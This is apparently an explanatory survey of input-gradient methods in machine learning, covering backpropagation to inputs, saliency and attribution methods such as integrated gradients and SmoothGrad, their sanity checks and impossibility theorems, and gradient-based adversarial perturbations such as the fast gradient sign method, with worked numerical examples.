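# Input-gradient methods in machine learning: saliency, adversarial perturbation and data correction

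## The input gradient and its three uses

The input gradient of a machine-learning model is the vector of partial derivatives of a chosen number, such as the model's output or its error, with respect to each input value, with the model's parameters held fixed. Each entry is the rate at which that number changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. An image classifier takes pixel values as inputs, so its input gradient has the same shape as the image. For a model that predicts a house's price from its floor area, age and distance to a station, the gradient has three entries.

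Researchers use this vector in three ways. Explanation methods display it to indicate which inputs a result depends on. Adversarial attacks change the input in the direction that increases the model's error, looking for small changes that make the model fail. Data-correction methods change the input in the opposite direction to reduce the error, on the assumption that the recorded data contain mistakes. The same large entry can therefore be read as an important feature, a weakness of the model or an error in the data, depending on the method, and the vector alone is not enough to determine which reading is right.

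### Backpropagation to the inputs

A model is a function f that takes inputs x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and contains adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to bring the outputs close to recorded targets y. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets. For numerical predictions, a common loss is half the squared error, L = ½(f(x) − y)². A classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded class. A model is differentiable if every step of this calculation has a derivative, so that a slight change in any input or weight changes the result roughly in proportion.

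The model f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the recorded input is (1, 1, 2) and the target is 1. The output is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the error f(x) − y is 1, and the loss is 0.5.

Backpropagation finds the derivatives of the loss by applying the chain rule from the end of the calculation to its beginning. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is the error, here 1. The output is a sum of weights times inputs, so its derivative with respect to each weight is the matching input, and its derivative with respect to each input is the matching weight. Multiplying these by the error gives a loss gradient of (1, 1, 2) for the weights and (2, −1, 0.5) for the inputs, though training needs only the weight gradient.

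In a deep network this happens at every layer. A layer multiplies its incoming values by a weight matrix W and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Backpropagation gives the layer a vector δ, the derivative of the loss with respect to those sums. Combining δ with the incoming values gives the gradient for W. Multiplying δ by the transpose of W gives the derivative with respect to the incoming values, which backpropagation uses to continue through the layer below. At the lowest layer the incoming values are the inputs, so this product is the input gradient. As Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) point out in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, the same backward pass produces both the input gradient and the weight gradient.

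The time this pass takes barely depends on the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so estimating the gradient by nudging each one in turn would take 150,529 runs of the model. A backward pass computes all the entries together, and Baydin and colleagues put the computation required at less than six times that of evaluating the function, and typically two or three times. When they timed a thermodynamic formula with 50 variables, numerical differences took 28.6 times as long as the formula itself, while backward differentiation took 1.96 times as long. The backward pass does need more memory, because the program must store the intermediate results of the forward calculation. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that working backwards takes less computation when a function has more inputs than outputs.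 A loss is the extreme case because it has only one output.

### One expansion, three uses

Let g be the gradient of f at x, and let d be a small change to the input. Then

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g·d,

where g·d = g₁d₁ + … + gₙdₙ. This is the first-order expansion. For a smooth function the part it leaves out shrinks with the square of the size of d, so halving the change cuts the mistake to about a quarter. For the linear model above there is no mistake at all. The same expansion holds for the loss, with the gradient of the loss in place of g.

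One use of g is to report it as an explanation of the model's output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the size of each weight ranks the pixels by importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image the expansion approximates it with a linear model whose weights are the entries of g. The paper's saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects a class score, using the absolute value of each entry of g or, for colour images, the largest absolute value across the three channels at each pixel. In the small example the map would be (2, 1, 0.5), ranking x₁ highest and x₃ lowest. Later methods such as integrated gradients and SmoothGrad combine gradients from several points.

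To raise the loss, an attacker chooses d to make g·d as large as possible within some limit. If no input may change by more than ε, each term gᵢdᵢ is largest when dᵢ equals ε with the sign of gᵢ. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy named this the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). With ε = 0.1, the method moves the example input to (1.1, 0.9, 2.1), which raises the output to 2.35 and the loss to ½ × 1.35² ≈ 0.91. The expansion of the loss gives 0.85, which is 0.06 too low because it omits the squared term. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, repeats smaller steps and keeps the total change within the limit.

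Lowering the loss takes the opposite sign. Here the target also fixes how far to go: the output has to fall by f(x) − y, so d must satisfy g·d = −(f(x) − y). Many changes do. The shortest in ordinary Euclidean length points straight along g, because any sideways component adds length without altering the output:

d = −(f(x) − y) g / ‖g‖².

In the example, ‖g‖² is 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25, so d = (−0.381, 0.190, −0.095). The corrected input is (0.619, 1.190, 1.905), which gives an output of 1 and a loss of zero. Correction methods for nonlinear models usually take many small steps down the loss instead. On this linear model, those steps follow the same line toward the same point. If each step is 0.1 times the current loss gradient, it multiplies the error by 0.475.

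Researchers who develop these methods know that they are closely related. *DenoGrad* (Alonso-Ramos, Aguilera-Martos et al., 2025) describes its method for cleaning tables and time series as an "inverse adversarial optimization process". It compares the update for an attack, x + η∇L, with its own correction, x − η∇L, where ∇L is the loss gradient and η is the step size. Explanation and attack are just as closely related. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) observes that subtracting a class's gradient from an image already amounts to an attack on that class. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) warns that an explanation that smooths away untidy gradients in an image's background may hide a sensitivity that an attacker can exploit.

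The formula for the shortest correction can also be used as an attack, which is how *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derived it. For a linear classifier that decides between two classes by the sign of f(x), the shortest change that reaches the boundary is −f(x)w/‖w‖², where w is the weight vector. This is the correction above with a target of zero. For a curved boundary, DeepFool recomputes the gradient and repeats the step until the class flips. An attack and a repair can therefore use the same arithmetic and differ in whether the target output is correct.

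### What separates the methods

The methods differ in which number they differentiate, the sign of the step, how they measure and limit the step's size, and what happens to the changed input.

The output and the loss have the same gradient in the example only because the error is 1. When the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is (f(x) − y) times the output gradient. With an error of 0.01 the loss gradient would be one hundredth as long, and with an error of zero it would vanish. The model would be equally sensitive to its inputs in each case, so a small loss gradient is not evidence that a model is insensitive. In a classifier, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the logits. Each logit's weight is the predicted probability of its class, with 1 subtracted for the recorded class.

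Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit rather than the probability, because a class can gain probability merely when the scores of other classes fall. But logits can change without affecting the probabilities. Softmax gives the same output when every logit rises by the same amount, and that amount may vary from input to input. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this to show how easily one can manipulate a network's input gradients, since adding the same function of the input to all the logits changes each logit's gradient without changing any prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey of explanation methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that an explanation has meaning only relative to the mathematical choices behind it, and they ask studies to report those choices.

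A saliency map usually drops the gradient's sign, and with it the information that raising x₂ lowers the output. An attack adds the gradient when it aims for any wrong answer. When it aims for a particular wrong answer, it subtracts the gradient to lower the loss measured against that answer, so a minus sign alone does not identify a correction.

The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule that turns a list of changes into one length. The max norm is the largest single change, the Euclidean norm is the square root of the summed squares, and the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A perturbation budget is the largest change that an attack may make, measured by a stated norm. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives the best change to a linear function under any norm of this family. The max norm leads to the sign step, the Euclidean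 norm to a step along the gradient, and the 1-norm to a change in the single input with the largest entry. For the example, with a budget of 0.1, the results are these:

| Norm | Change that raises the loss most | New output | New loss | Smallest change that removes the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 2.35 | 0.91 | (−0.286, 0.286, −0.286) |
| Euclidean | (0.087, −0.044, 0.022) | 2.23 | 0.76 | (−0.381, 0.190, −0.095) |
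| 1-norm | (0.1, 0, 0) | 2.20 | 0.72 | (−0.5, 0, 0) |

For nonlinear models, the sign step and the Euclidean step remain nearly optimal when the budget is small. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the loss rises by ε times a norm of its gradient, with a remainder of order ε². For a max-norm budget, that norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which can be large in an image with many thousands of pixels even if each entry is tiny.

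An attacker can justify a budget by what the change would mean in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues argue from the precision of the data. Many digital images store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that size. For a correction, the last column of the table matters more. All three changes bring the output to exactly 1, but each norm assumes a different pattern of errors in the record: equal errors in all three inputs, errors in proportion to the gradient, or an error in x₁ alone.

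Units matter for the same reason. If x₁ were measured in units a tenth the size, its value would be 10 and its weight 0.2, and the largest part of the Euclidean correction would move from x₁ to x₂, which would rise by 0.775. Alonso-Ramos and colleagues first rescale every variable to the same spread, which removes the dependence on units but still treats an error of one standard deviation as equally plausible in every column.

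Finally, the methods differ in whether they change the input and how they use the result. A saliency map leaves the input unchanged. An adversarial input is used for one test or added as an extra training example. A correction replaces the recorded value or is stored alongside it as an adjustment, and it affects every model later trained on the data. This makes a wrong correction harder to notice than a wrong explanation, which doesn't alter the data.

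### History

Baydin and colleagues report that Linnainmaa's 1970 work is often cited as the first description of the backward method used in backpropagation, followed by Werbos in 1974, and they credit Rumelhart and colleagues with making backpropagation famous in 1986. Network inversion, which lowers an error by changing the input, came soon afterwards. It searches for an input that produces a given output. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, attribute it to Williams and report that Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, rediscovered it independently. In 1995 Weigend, Zimmermann and Neuneier applied the idea to faulty data with Clearning, which corrects the training inputs while the network learns. Zimmermann and Neuneier later noted in *The Observer-Observation Dilemma in Neuro-Forecasting*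 that ordinary backpropagation already computes everything the correction needs. Later work used the input gradient for explanation. Erhan and colleagues (2009) searched for inputs that strongly activate a chosen neuron, Baehrens and colleagues (2010) used a gradient to explain individual classifications, and Simonyan and colleagues applied both ideas to large image classifiers in 2013. At about the same time, Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples using a slow optimisation, which the sign step of 2014 reduced to a single gradient computation.

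### A wrong value with a small gradient

Now suppose that the true input in the example was (1, 1, 0), and that a faulty sensor added 2 to the third value. For the true input, the model outputs exactly 1. The model and the target were both right, and the whole loss came from the error in x₃.

The Euclidean correction lowered x₃ by 0.095, less than a twentieth of the required change. It also changed x₁ by 0.381 and x₂ by 0.190, although both were already correct. The distance from the true input fell only from 2 to 1.95, but the corrected record fits its target perfectly, so checking the loss would not reveal the remaining error.

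This is because the loss gradient is the error, f(x) − y, times the output gradient. The error is the same for every entry, so the entries differ only through the model's sensitivity to each input. They would be the same if x₁ were 0.5 too high, if x₂ were 1 too low, if x₃ were 2 too high, or if the inputs were all correct and the target should have been 2. The input with the smallest gradient needs the largest error to produce the same misfit, but the gradient step corrects it the least. The saliency ranking, with x₃ at the bottom, still describes the model accurately, but it is a poor guide to which value is wrong.

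In early work on network inversion, Linden and Kindermann noted that the input they recovered was not unique and depended on the starting point. Lu and colleagues explain that infinitely many inputs generally produce a given output, so choosing one requires a further rule, such as closeness to a reference point. In the example, the candidates form the plane 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ = 1, which contains both the true input and the corrected one, 1.95 apart. Alonso-Ramos and colleagues, who adjust targets together with inputs, also acknowledge that their method does not guarantee recovery of the true values. They add that if errors are systematic, the model may learn the bias as if it were signal, and the correction would then preserve it.

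Locating the faulty value requires information from outside the loss, and one source is the pattern of the other data. Real inputs occupy very little of the input space, and pixels with random values almost never form a photograph. The data manifold is the region near which real data lie, usually of much lower dimension than the whole space, and an off-manifold direction is one along which real data do not vary. If all the other records in the example had a third value close to 0, the manifold would be the plane x₃ = 0. The recorded input would be 2 units from this plane, and the nearest point on the plane would be (1, 1, 0), the true input. The step along the loss gradient runs mostly parallel to the plane and ends 1.905 units from it.

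## Reading the gradient as an explanation

An explanation method gives each input value a score for its importance to a model's output. Importance can mean sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input value changed, or attribution, which is the input's share of the output, usually measured against a reference output. Suppose a house-price model adds value for floor area only up to 200 square metres. For a 250-square-metre house, floor area may account for most of the predicted price, although one more square metre would not change that price.

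The input gradient measures how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its input. Several methods combine the gradient with other quantities to produce an attribution, and many disagreements about saliency maps arise because people confuse sensitivity with attribution.

### Four formulas

In the formulas below, f is the chosen output, usually the logit of one class. The plain gradient gives input i the score

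∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest absolute scores to lie on the object that the model had recognised. They tested this by using saliency maps to locate objects. They sampled the object's colours from the top 5% of pixels in each map and the background colours from the bottom 30%. A standard segmentation program then separated the two, and they drew a box around the largest object region. This gave an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The network was trained only on image labels, without boxes, so its gradients clearly carry information about where objects are. However, the result also relied on the colour segmentation, which they used because a map may mark only an object's most distinctive part.

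Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the input value:

xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying the gradient by the input makes sense for a linear model, where the product of a weight and an input is that input's contribution to the total. But a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0, so if 0 stands for black, the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

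Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The user first chooses a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance between them:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

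The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

(1/n) · Σₖ ∂f(x + noiseₖ)/∂xᵢ.

Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad to reduce the speckle in plain gradient maps. They found that the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated sharply as they changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see. SmoothGrad removes such fluctuations by averaging the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image. Noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference.

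For the linear model of the previous section, f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ with the input (1, 1, 2), the four methods give these scores:

| Method | What it measures | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Change in the output per small change in the input | (2, −1, 0.5) |
| Gradient times input | Contribution compared with zero, if the slope stays constant | (2, −1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Share of the change in output since the baseline | (2, −1, 1) |
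| SmoothGrad | Average sensitivity in the neighbourhood of the input | (2, −1, 0.5) |

The third input has the smallest gradient, but it contributes as much as the second because its value is twice as large.

The case for SmoothGrad rests on how its maps look. Smilkov and colleagues judged them by eye on 200 images and acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a plain gradient map might accurately show what the network uses. *AdaptGrad* (2024) also points out that some noisy copies contain values outside the valid range, such as pixels darker than black, and that the model's behaviour there adds noise to the map. The paper puts the share of this noise at up to 12.62%.

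### Saturation and the choice of baseline

The function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) rises steeply from zero and then levels off, which is called saturation. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the output rises by 0.993 while the slope, 5exp(−5x), falls from 5 to 0.034. At x = 1, the plain gradient and gradient times input both give x a score of 0.034, even though x is the only input and produced the whole output. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.2 gives an average slope of only 0.056, because nearly all of its samples lie on the flat part of the curve.

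Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero recovers the full rise:

(1 − 0) · ∫₀¹ 5exp(−5α) dα = 1 − exp(−5) = 0.993.

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, and they advise users to check that the scores add up to the change in output. The check is useful here because their formula gives 0.874 with 20 points, which is 12% too low, and 0.944 with 50.

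Both 0.034 and 0.993 are correct, but they measure different things. Raising x by 0.01 would raise the output by only about 0.0003, whereas lowering x to zero would remove the whole output. The second figure depends on how the model behaves far from the recorded input, and almost two thirds of it comes from the first fifth of the line, between x = 0 and x = 0.2.

The attribution also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5 instead of zero, it falls to 0.075. Sarpong and Commey list common choices, including zeros, the average of the data, a training sample and a blurred copy of the image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero. An output near zero is not sufficient, because an adversarially perturbed picture of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", and using it as the baseline could leave traces of the microscope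 in the attribution.

Methods can give different attributions even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f(x) = min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). On the straight line between these points, x₁ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients credits the whole output to x₁. Another method, which changes one input at a time and averages over the possible orders, credits half the output to each input, because the output rises only when the second of the two inputs changes. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only method based on a single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they call the choice between these two answers "somewhat subjective".

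Such scores can still help find faults in a model. In a model that predicts the activity of molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this to a flaw in the network's design that kept it from fully combining information about atoms and bonds. In a model that classifies questions, they found that the name "charles" had become a cue for a yes-or-no answer.

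### Randomising the weights and labels

A saliency map can look convincing without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no trained model, yet its pictures closely resemble some saliency maps.

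"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" introduced two tests of whether a map depends on the model. The first replaces the learned weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the map at each stage with the original. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a large image classifier. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they cannot explain how the images relate to their labels.

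The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each layer of the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many layers had random weights. The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on the measure. A bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the absolute scores still correlated in rank with those from the trained network. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights.

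The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from the baseline, and randomising the weights doesn't change the input. In images of handwritten digits the background is zero, so every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape stays visible. Adebayo and colleagues also showed how a network's structure can produce edges by itself. In a single layer of 3-by-3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the gradient changes there too.

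Later papers defended these methods or modified them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, for every tested method with an unmodified backward pass, the maps change when the weights are randomized. For integrated gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation came close to zero once the last layer was randomized and stayed there. This agrees with the signed result of Adebayo and colleagues, so the disagreement is largely about whether to judge a map by its scores or its appearance. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposes a modified form of gradient times input. When the model was trained on shuffled labels, the original method still showed the shape of a handwritten 3, but the modified one did not.

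A map that fails the tests is unsuitable for debugging a model, but passing them is only a minimum requirement. A pass shows only that the map changes with the weights, which would also be true of a meaningless picture generated from them. Adebayo and colleagues present the tests as a starting point for evaluation, not as a verdict on existing methods.

### Shifting the inputs

Another test is to make a change that should not affect an explanation. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, reaching 98.3% accuracy. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network, adjusting the constants in the first layer to compensate. The second network has the same weights and gives the same output for every image.

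The same change to the small linear model, with u₃ = x₃ − 2, turns it into 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5u₃ + 1. The input (1, 1, 2) becomes (1, 1, 0), while the output is still 2 and the gradient is still (2, −1, 0.5). But gradient times input now gives the third value a score of 0 instead of 1. Switching from kelvin to degrees Celsius would have the same kind of effect.

In the experiment, the plain gradient gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zeros but passed with a black image, in which every pixel had the lowest value in the data. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the inputs by a faint drawing of a cat, so that the shift varied from pixel to pixel. Integrated gradients then failed with both baselines, and a cat appeared in the explanation of a digit.

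For integrated gradients, these failures come from a baseline that did not move with the data. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists among the method's properties that the scores stay the same if the baseline shifts along with the input and the model. In the linear example, shifting the baseline from x₃ = 0 to u₃ = −2 returns the third score to (0 − (−2)) × 0.5 = 1. A user who knows how the data were prepared can therefore adjust the baseline to match, but must still decide which baseline represents an absent signal. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data first, which would undo this particular shift, but warn that this would not cover every transformation. They also note that a person would spot a cat in an image but might miss a similar distortion in audio or text.

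### Testing whether large gradients mark useful pixels

The plain gradient passes both of these tests, but neither shows whether the pixels with large gradients matter for the task. Deleting pixels and measuring the loss of accuracy is not a clean test, because the model has never seen images with holes in them and may fail for that reason. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) avoid this by retraining. Their method, DiffROAR, appears in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* and works as follows:

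1. Train a classifier and rank the pixels of every image by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set the rest to zero.
3. Train a new network on each copy, and subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

If large gradients mark informative pixels, the result is positive. A random ranking gives zero on average.

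The results were positive for a small network that read house numbers, but no better than random for most values of k on pictures of clothing. For standard residual networks on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. With k at 20% on CIFAR-10, three other network designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while adversarially trained versions scored about 15.

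Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained network may rely on features that the original ignored, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the original. Retraining also cannot help when every pixel carries the same information. They therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the useful pixels are known. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and a square patch that is the same for both classes, placed one above the other in random order. Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the patch changed almost none of their predictions. Yet their gradients highlighted both the digit and the patch.

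When Shah and colleagues always placed the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They concluded that a gradient can mark places where useful features occur in other images, which they called feature leakage. Networks trained with the digit at the top were only about 55% accurate when it moved to the bottom, so they had learned positions as well as shapes. This answers the possible objection that an image network should recognise a digit wherever it appears.

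A simpler dataset shows leakage exactly. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. Networks with one wide hidden layer classified every example correctly, but their gradients were equally large at all of the first five positions and zero at the last five. Shah and colleagues proved that the same pattern occurs, even with a little noise, in an infinitely wide network that separates the classes by the widest possible margin.

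This gradient is a reasonable measure of sensitivity, because a +1 in any of the five positions would raise the score. Shah and colleagues accept that the effect seems natural in hindsight. But they worry that people who use saliency maps to see which part of a particular image led to the prediction would wrongly conclude that the patch did. Gradient times input would pick out the right position in the ten-number inputs, because the other nine values are zero. It would not have this advantage in BlockMNIST, where the patch is not blank.

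The result also does not depend on using logit gradients, which can change without changing the predictions. Shah and colleagues reached the same conclusions with loss gradients, where such changes cancel because the weights on the logit gradients sum to zero.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed. For example, Liu and colleagues studied eligibility rules for cancer trials and took scores near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines this practice. Its main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions,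 and so does SHAP, a widely used method that averages an input's effect over different combinations of the other inputs.

Models with the same attribution score can respond differently to a small change in the input. For example, two models with a single input x both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 1. The first rises steadily, with f(x) = x. The second climbs to 1.1 at x = 0.9 and then falls with a slope of −1. Completeness requires a score of 1 for x in both cases, but raising x slightly would increase the first model's output and decrease the second's. A third model falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.9 and then climbs back to 1 at x = 1, so x gets a score of zero even though the slope at the actual input is 1.

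The theorem generalises this construction. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and must tell which of two ways a model responds to one input near its recorded value. For each behaviour, take the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that behave that way. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, and a coin flip already reaches 1. The proof requires a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models flexible enough to behave differently in the neighbourhood and at the baseline. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

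The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may never produce such awkward models. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random and suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each attribution method to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the feature had a substantial effect, both within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

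Several options remain. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for sufficiently small changes. Nor does it stop integrated gradients from doing what its formula promises, which is to divide up the change in output since the baseline. A user who wants to know about larger changes can simply make them and run the model. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. To detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ, n random trials succeed with a probability of at least

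1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, five trials are enough for a 92% detection rate. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to reach a detection rate above 90%.

A different limit applies when inputs carry the same information. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every record, the models 2x₁ and 2x₂ make identical predictions on the data, but their gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2). *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is stable if equally good models produce the same one, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. In the example, a faithful ranking must put x₁ first for one model and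 x₂ first for the other, so it cannot be stable. Declaring a tie would make it stable but not complete. A gradient can therefore describe one trained model correctly and still be poor evidence about which measurement matters in the world.

### Text, transformers and models with known answers

A word cannot change by a small amount, so researchers take the gradient with respect to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words or parts of words. They then combine the results into one score per word. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a translation system, using 100 to 1,000 points on each line from baseline to input because the model was highly nonlinear. The method attributed the German "morgen" mostly to the English "morning". Their baseline set the embeddings to zero, which corresponds to no actual text. The same calculation works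 on transformers, the networks behind current language models, and the user must still choose a baseline.

Researchers also continue to use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image transformer designed to show which patches of an image it uses. The rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was low, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This result supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the model's weights.

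Stronger evidence comes from models whose workings are known in advance. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand so that each detects one group of atoms in a molecule. The networks, which pass information between connected atoms, made no mistakes on millions of real molecules. Because the atoms responsible for each detection are known, any error in an explanation comes from the explanation method.

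Matuszek and colleagues built each of the 14 networks with two alternative final steps, one of which takes the maximum over all atoms. Both versions classify the molecules perfectly. A method succeeded on a network if it ranked every relevant atom above every irrelevant one in all the molecules that contained the group. With the maximum, integrated gradients and the plain gradient each succeeded on one network. With the other final step, integrated gradients succeeded on 11 networks and the plain gradient on none.

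The plain gradient fails with the alternative step because the output saturates. The step caps the output at 1, so once the network has found a full match, small changes to the input have no effect and the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline of zeros, which in these networks is equivalent to removing every atom. Even so, it sometimes gave an irrelevant carbon atom a higher score than part of the group that the network was detecting. Matuszek and colleagues also built a network that detects its group reliably, but for which integrated gradients spreads the scores across the whole molecule. They do not claim that such failures are common in trained networks.

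## Raising the loss: adversarial perturbation

Explanation methods only examine the input gradient, whereas an attacker uses it to find a perturbation d, of size at most ε, that makes the loss L(x + d) as large as possible. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so most attacks use the first-order approximation L(x) + g·d, where g is now the gradient of the loss.

### The best step for a linearised loss

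Suppose that no input may change by more than ε. Each term of g·d then satisfies gᵢdᵢ ≤ |gᵢ||dᵢ| ≤ ε|gᵢ|, so

g·d ≤ ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁.

Setting dᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ) turns every inequality into an equality, so this choice, known as the fast gradient sign method, exactly maximises the linearised loss. An input with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, because each input has its own limit and moving less would gain nothing.

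A Euclidean limit makes the inputs share one budget. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·d ≤ ‖g‖₂‖d‖₂ ≤ ε‖g‖₂, with equality when d points along the gradient:

d = εg/‖g‖₂.

Now each input changes in proportion to its gradient, since spending the budget on an insensitive input would waste it.

Tables and forecasts often mix units, so a single ε for every column makes little sense. The first derivation also works with a separate limit εᵢ for each input. The best step changes each input by εᵢ·sign(gᵢ), which raises the linearised loss by the sum of εᵢ|gᵢ| over all inputs. For a house-price model, the attacker could allow changes of up to two square metres in floor area and six months in age.

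For some models, the sign step is also optimal for the true loss. Goodfellow and colleagues give the example of logistic regression, which computes a linear score and converts it into a probability. The loss always rises as the score moves toward the wrong class, so the change that moves the score furthest in that direction also raises the loss the most. Their model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.25, the sign step raised this to 99%, although people can still read the digits.

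### Many small changes in high dimension

Suppose a linear score over the 150,528 values of a colour image has weights that are all either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes each value by 1/255 and matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01/255 = 5.9. With random signs, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by only 0.015. The attack therefore moves the score 388 times as far as noise of the same size, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs.

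This is also why testing a model on random noise is a poor way to measure its resistance to attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added to every pixel. These networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of sign-step images, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

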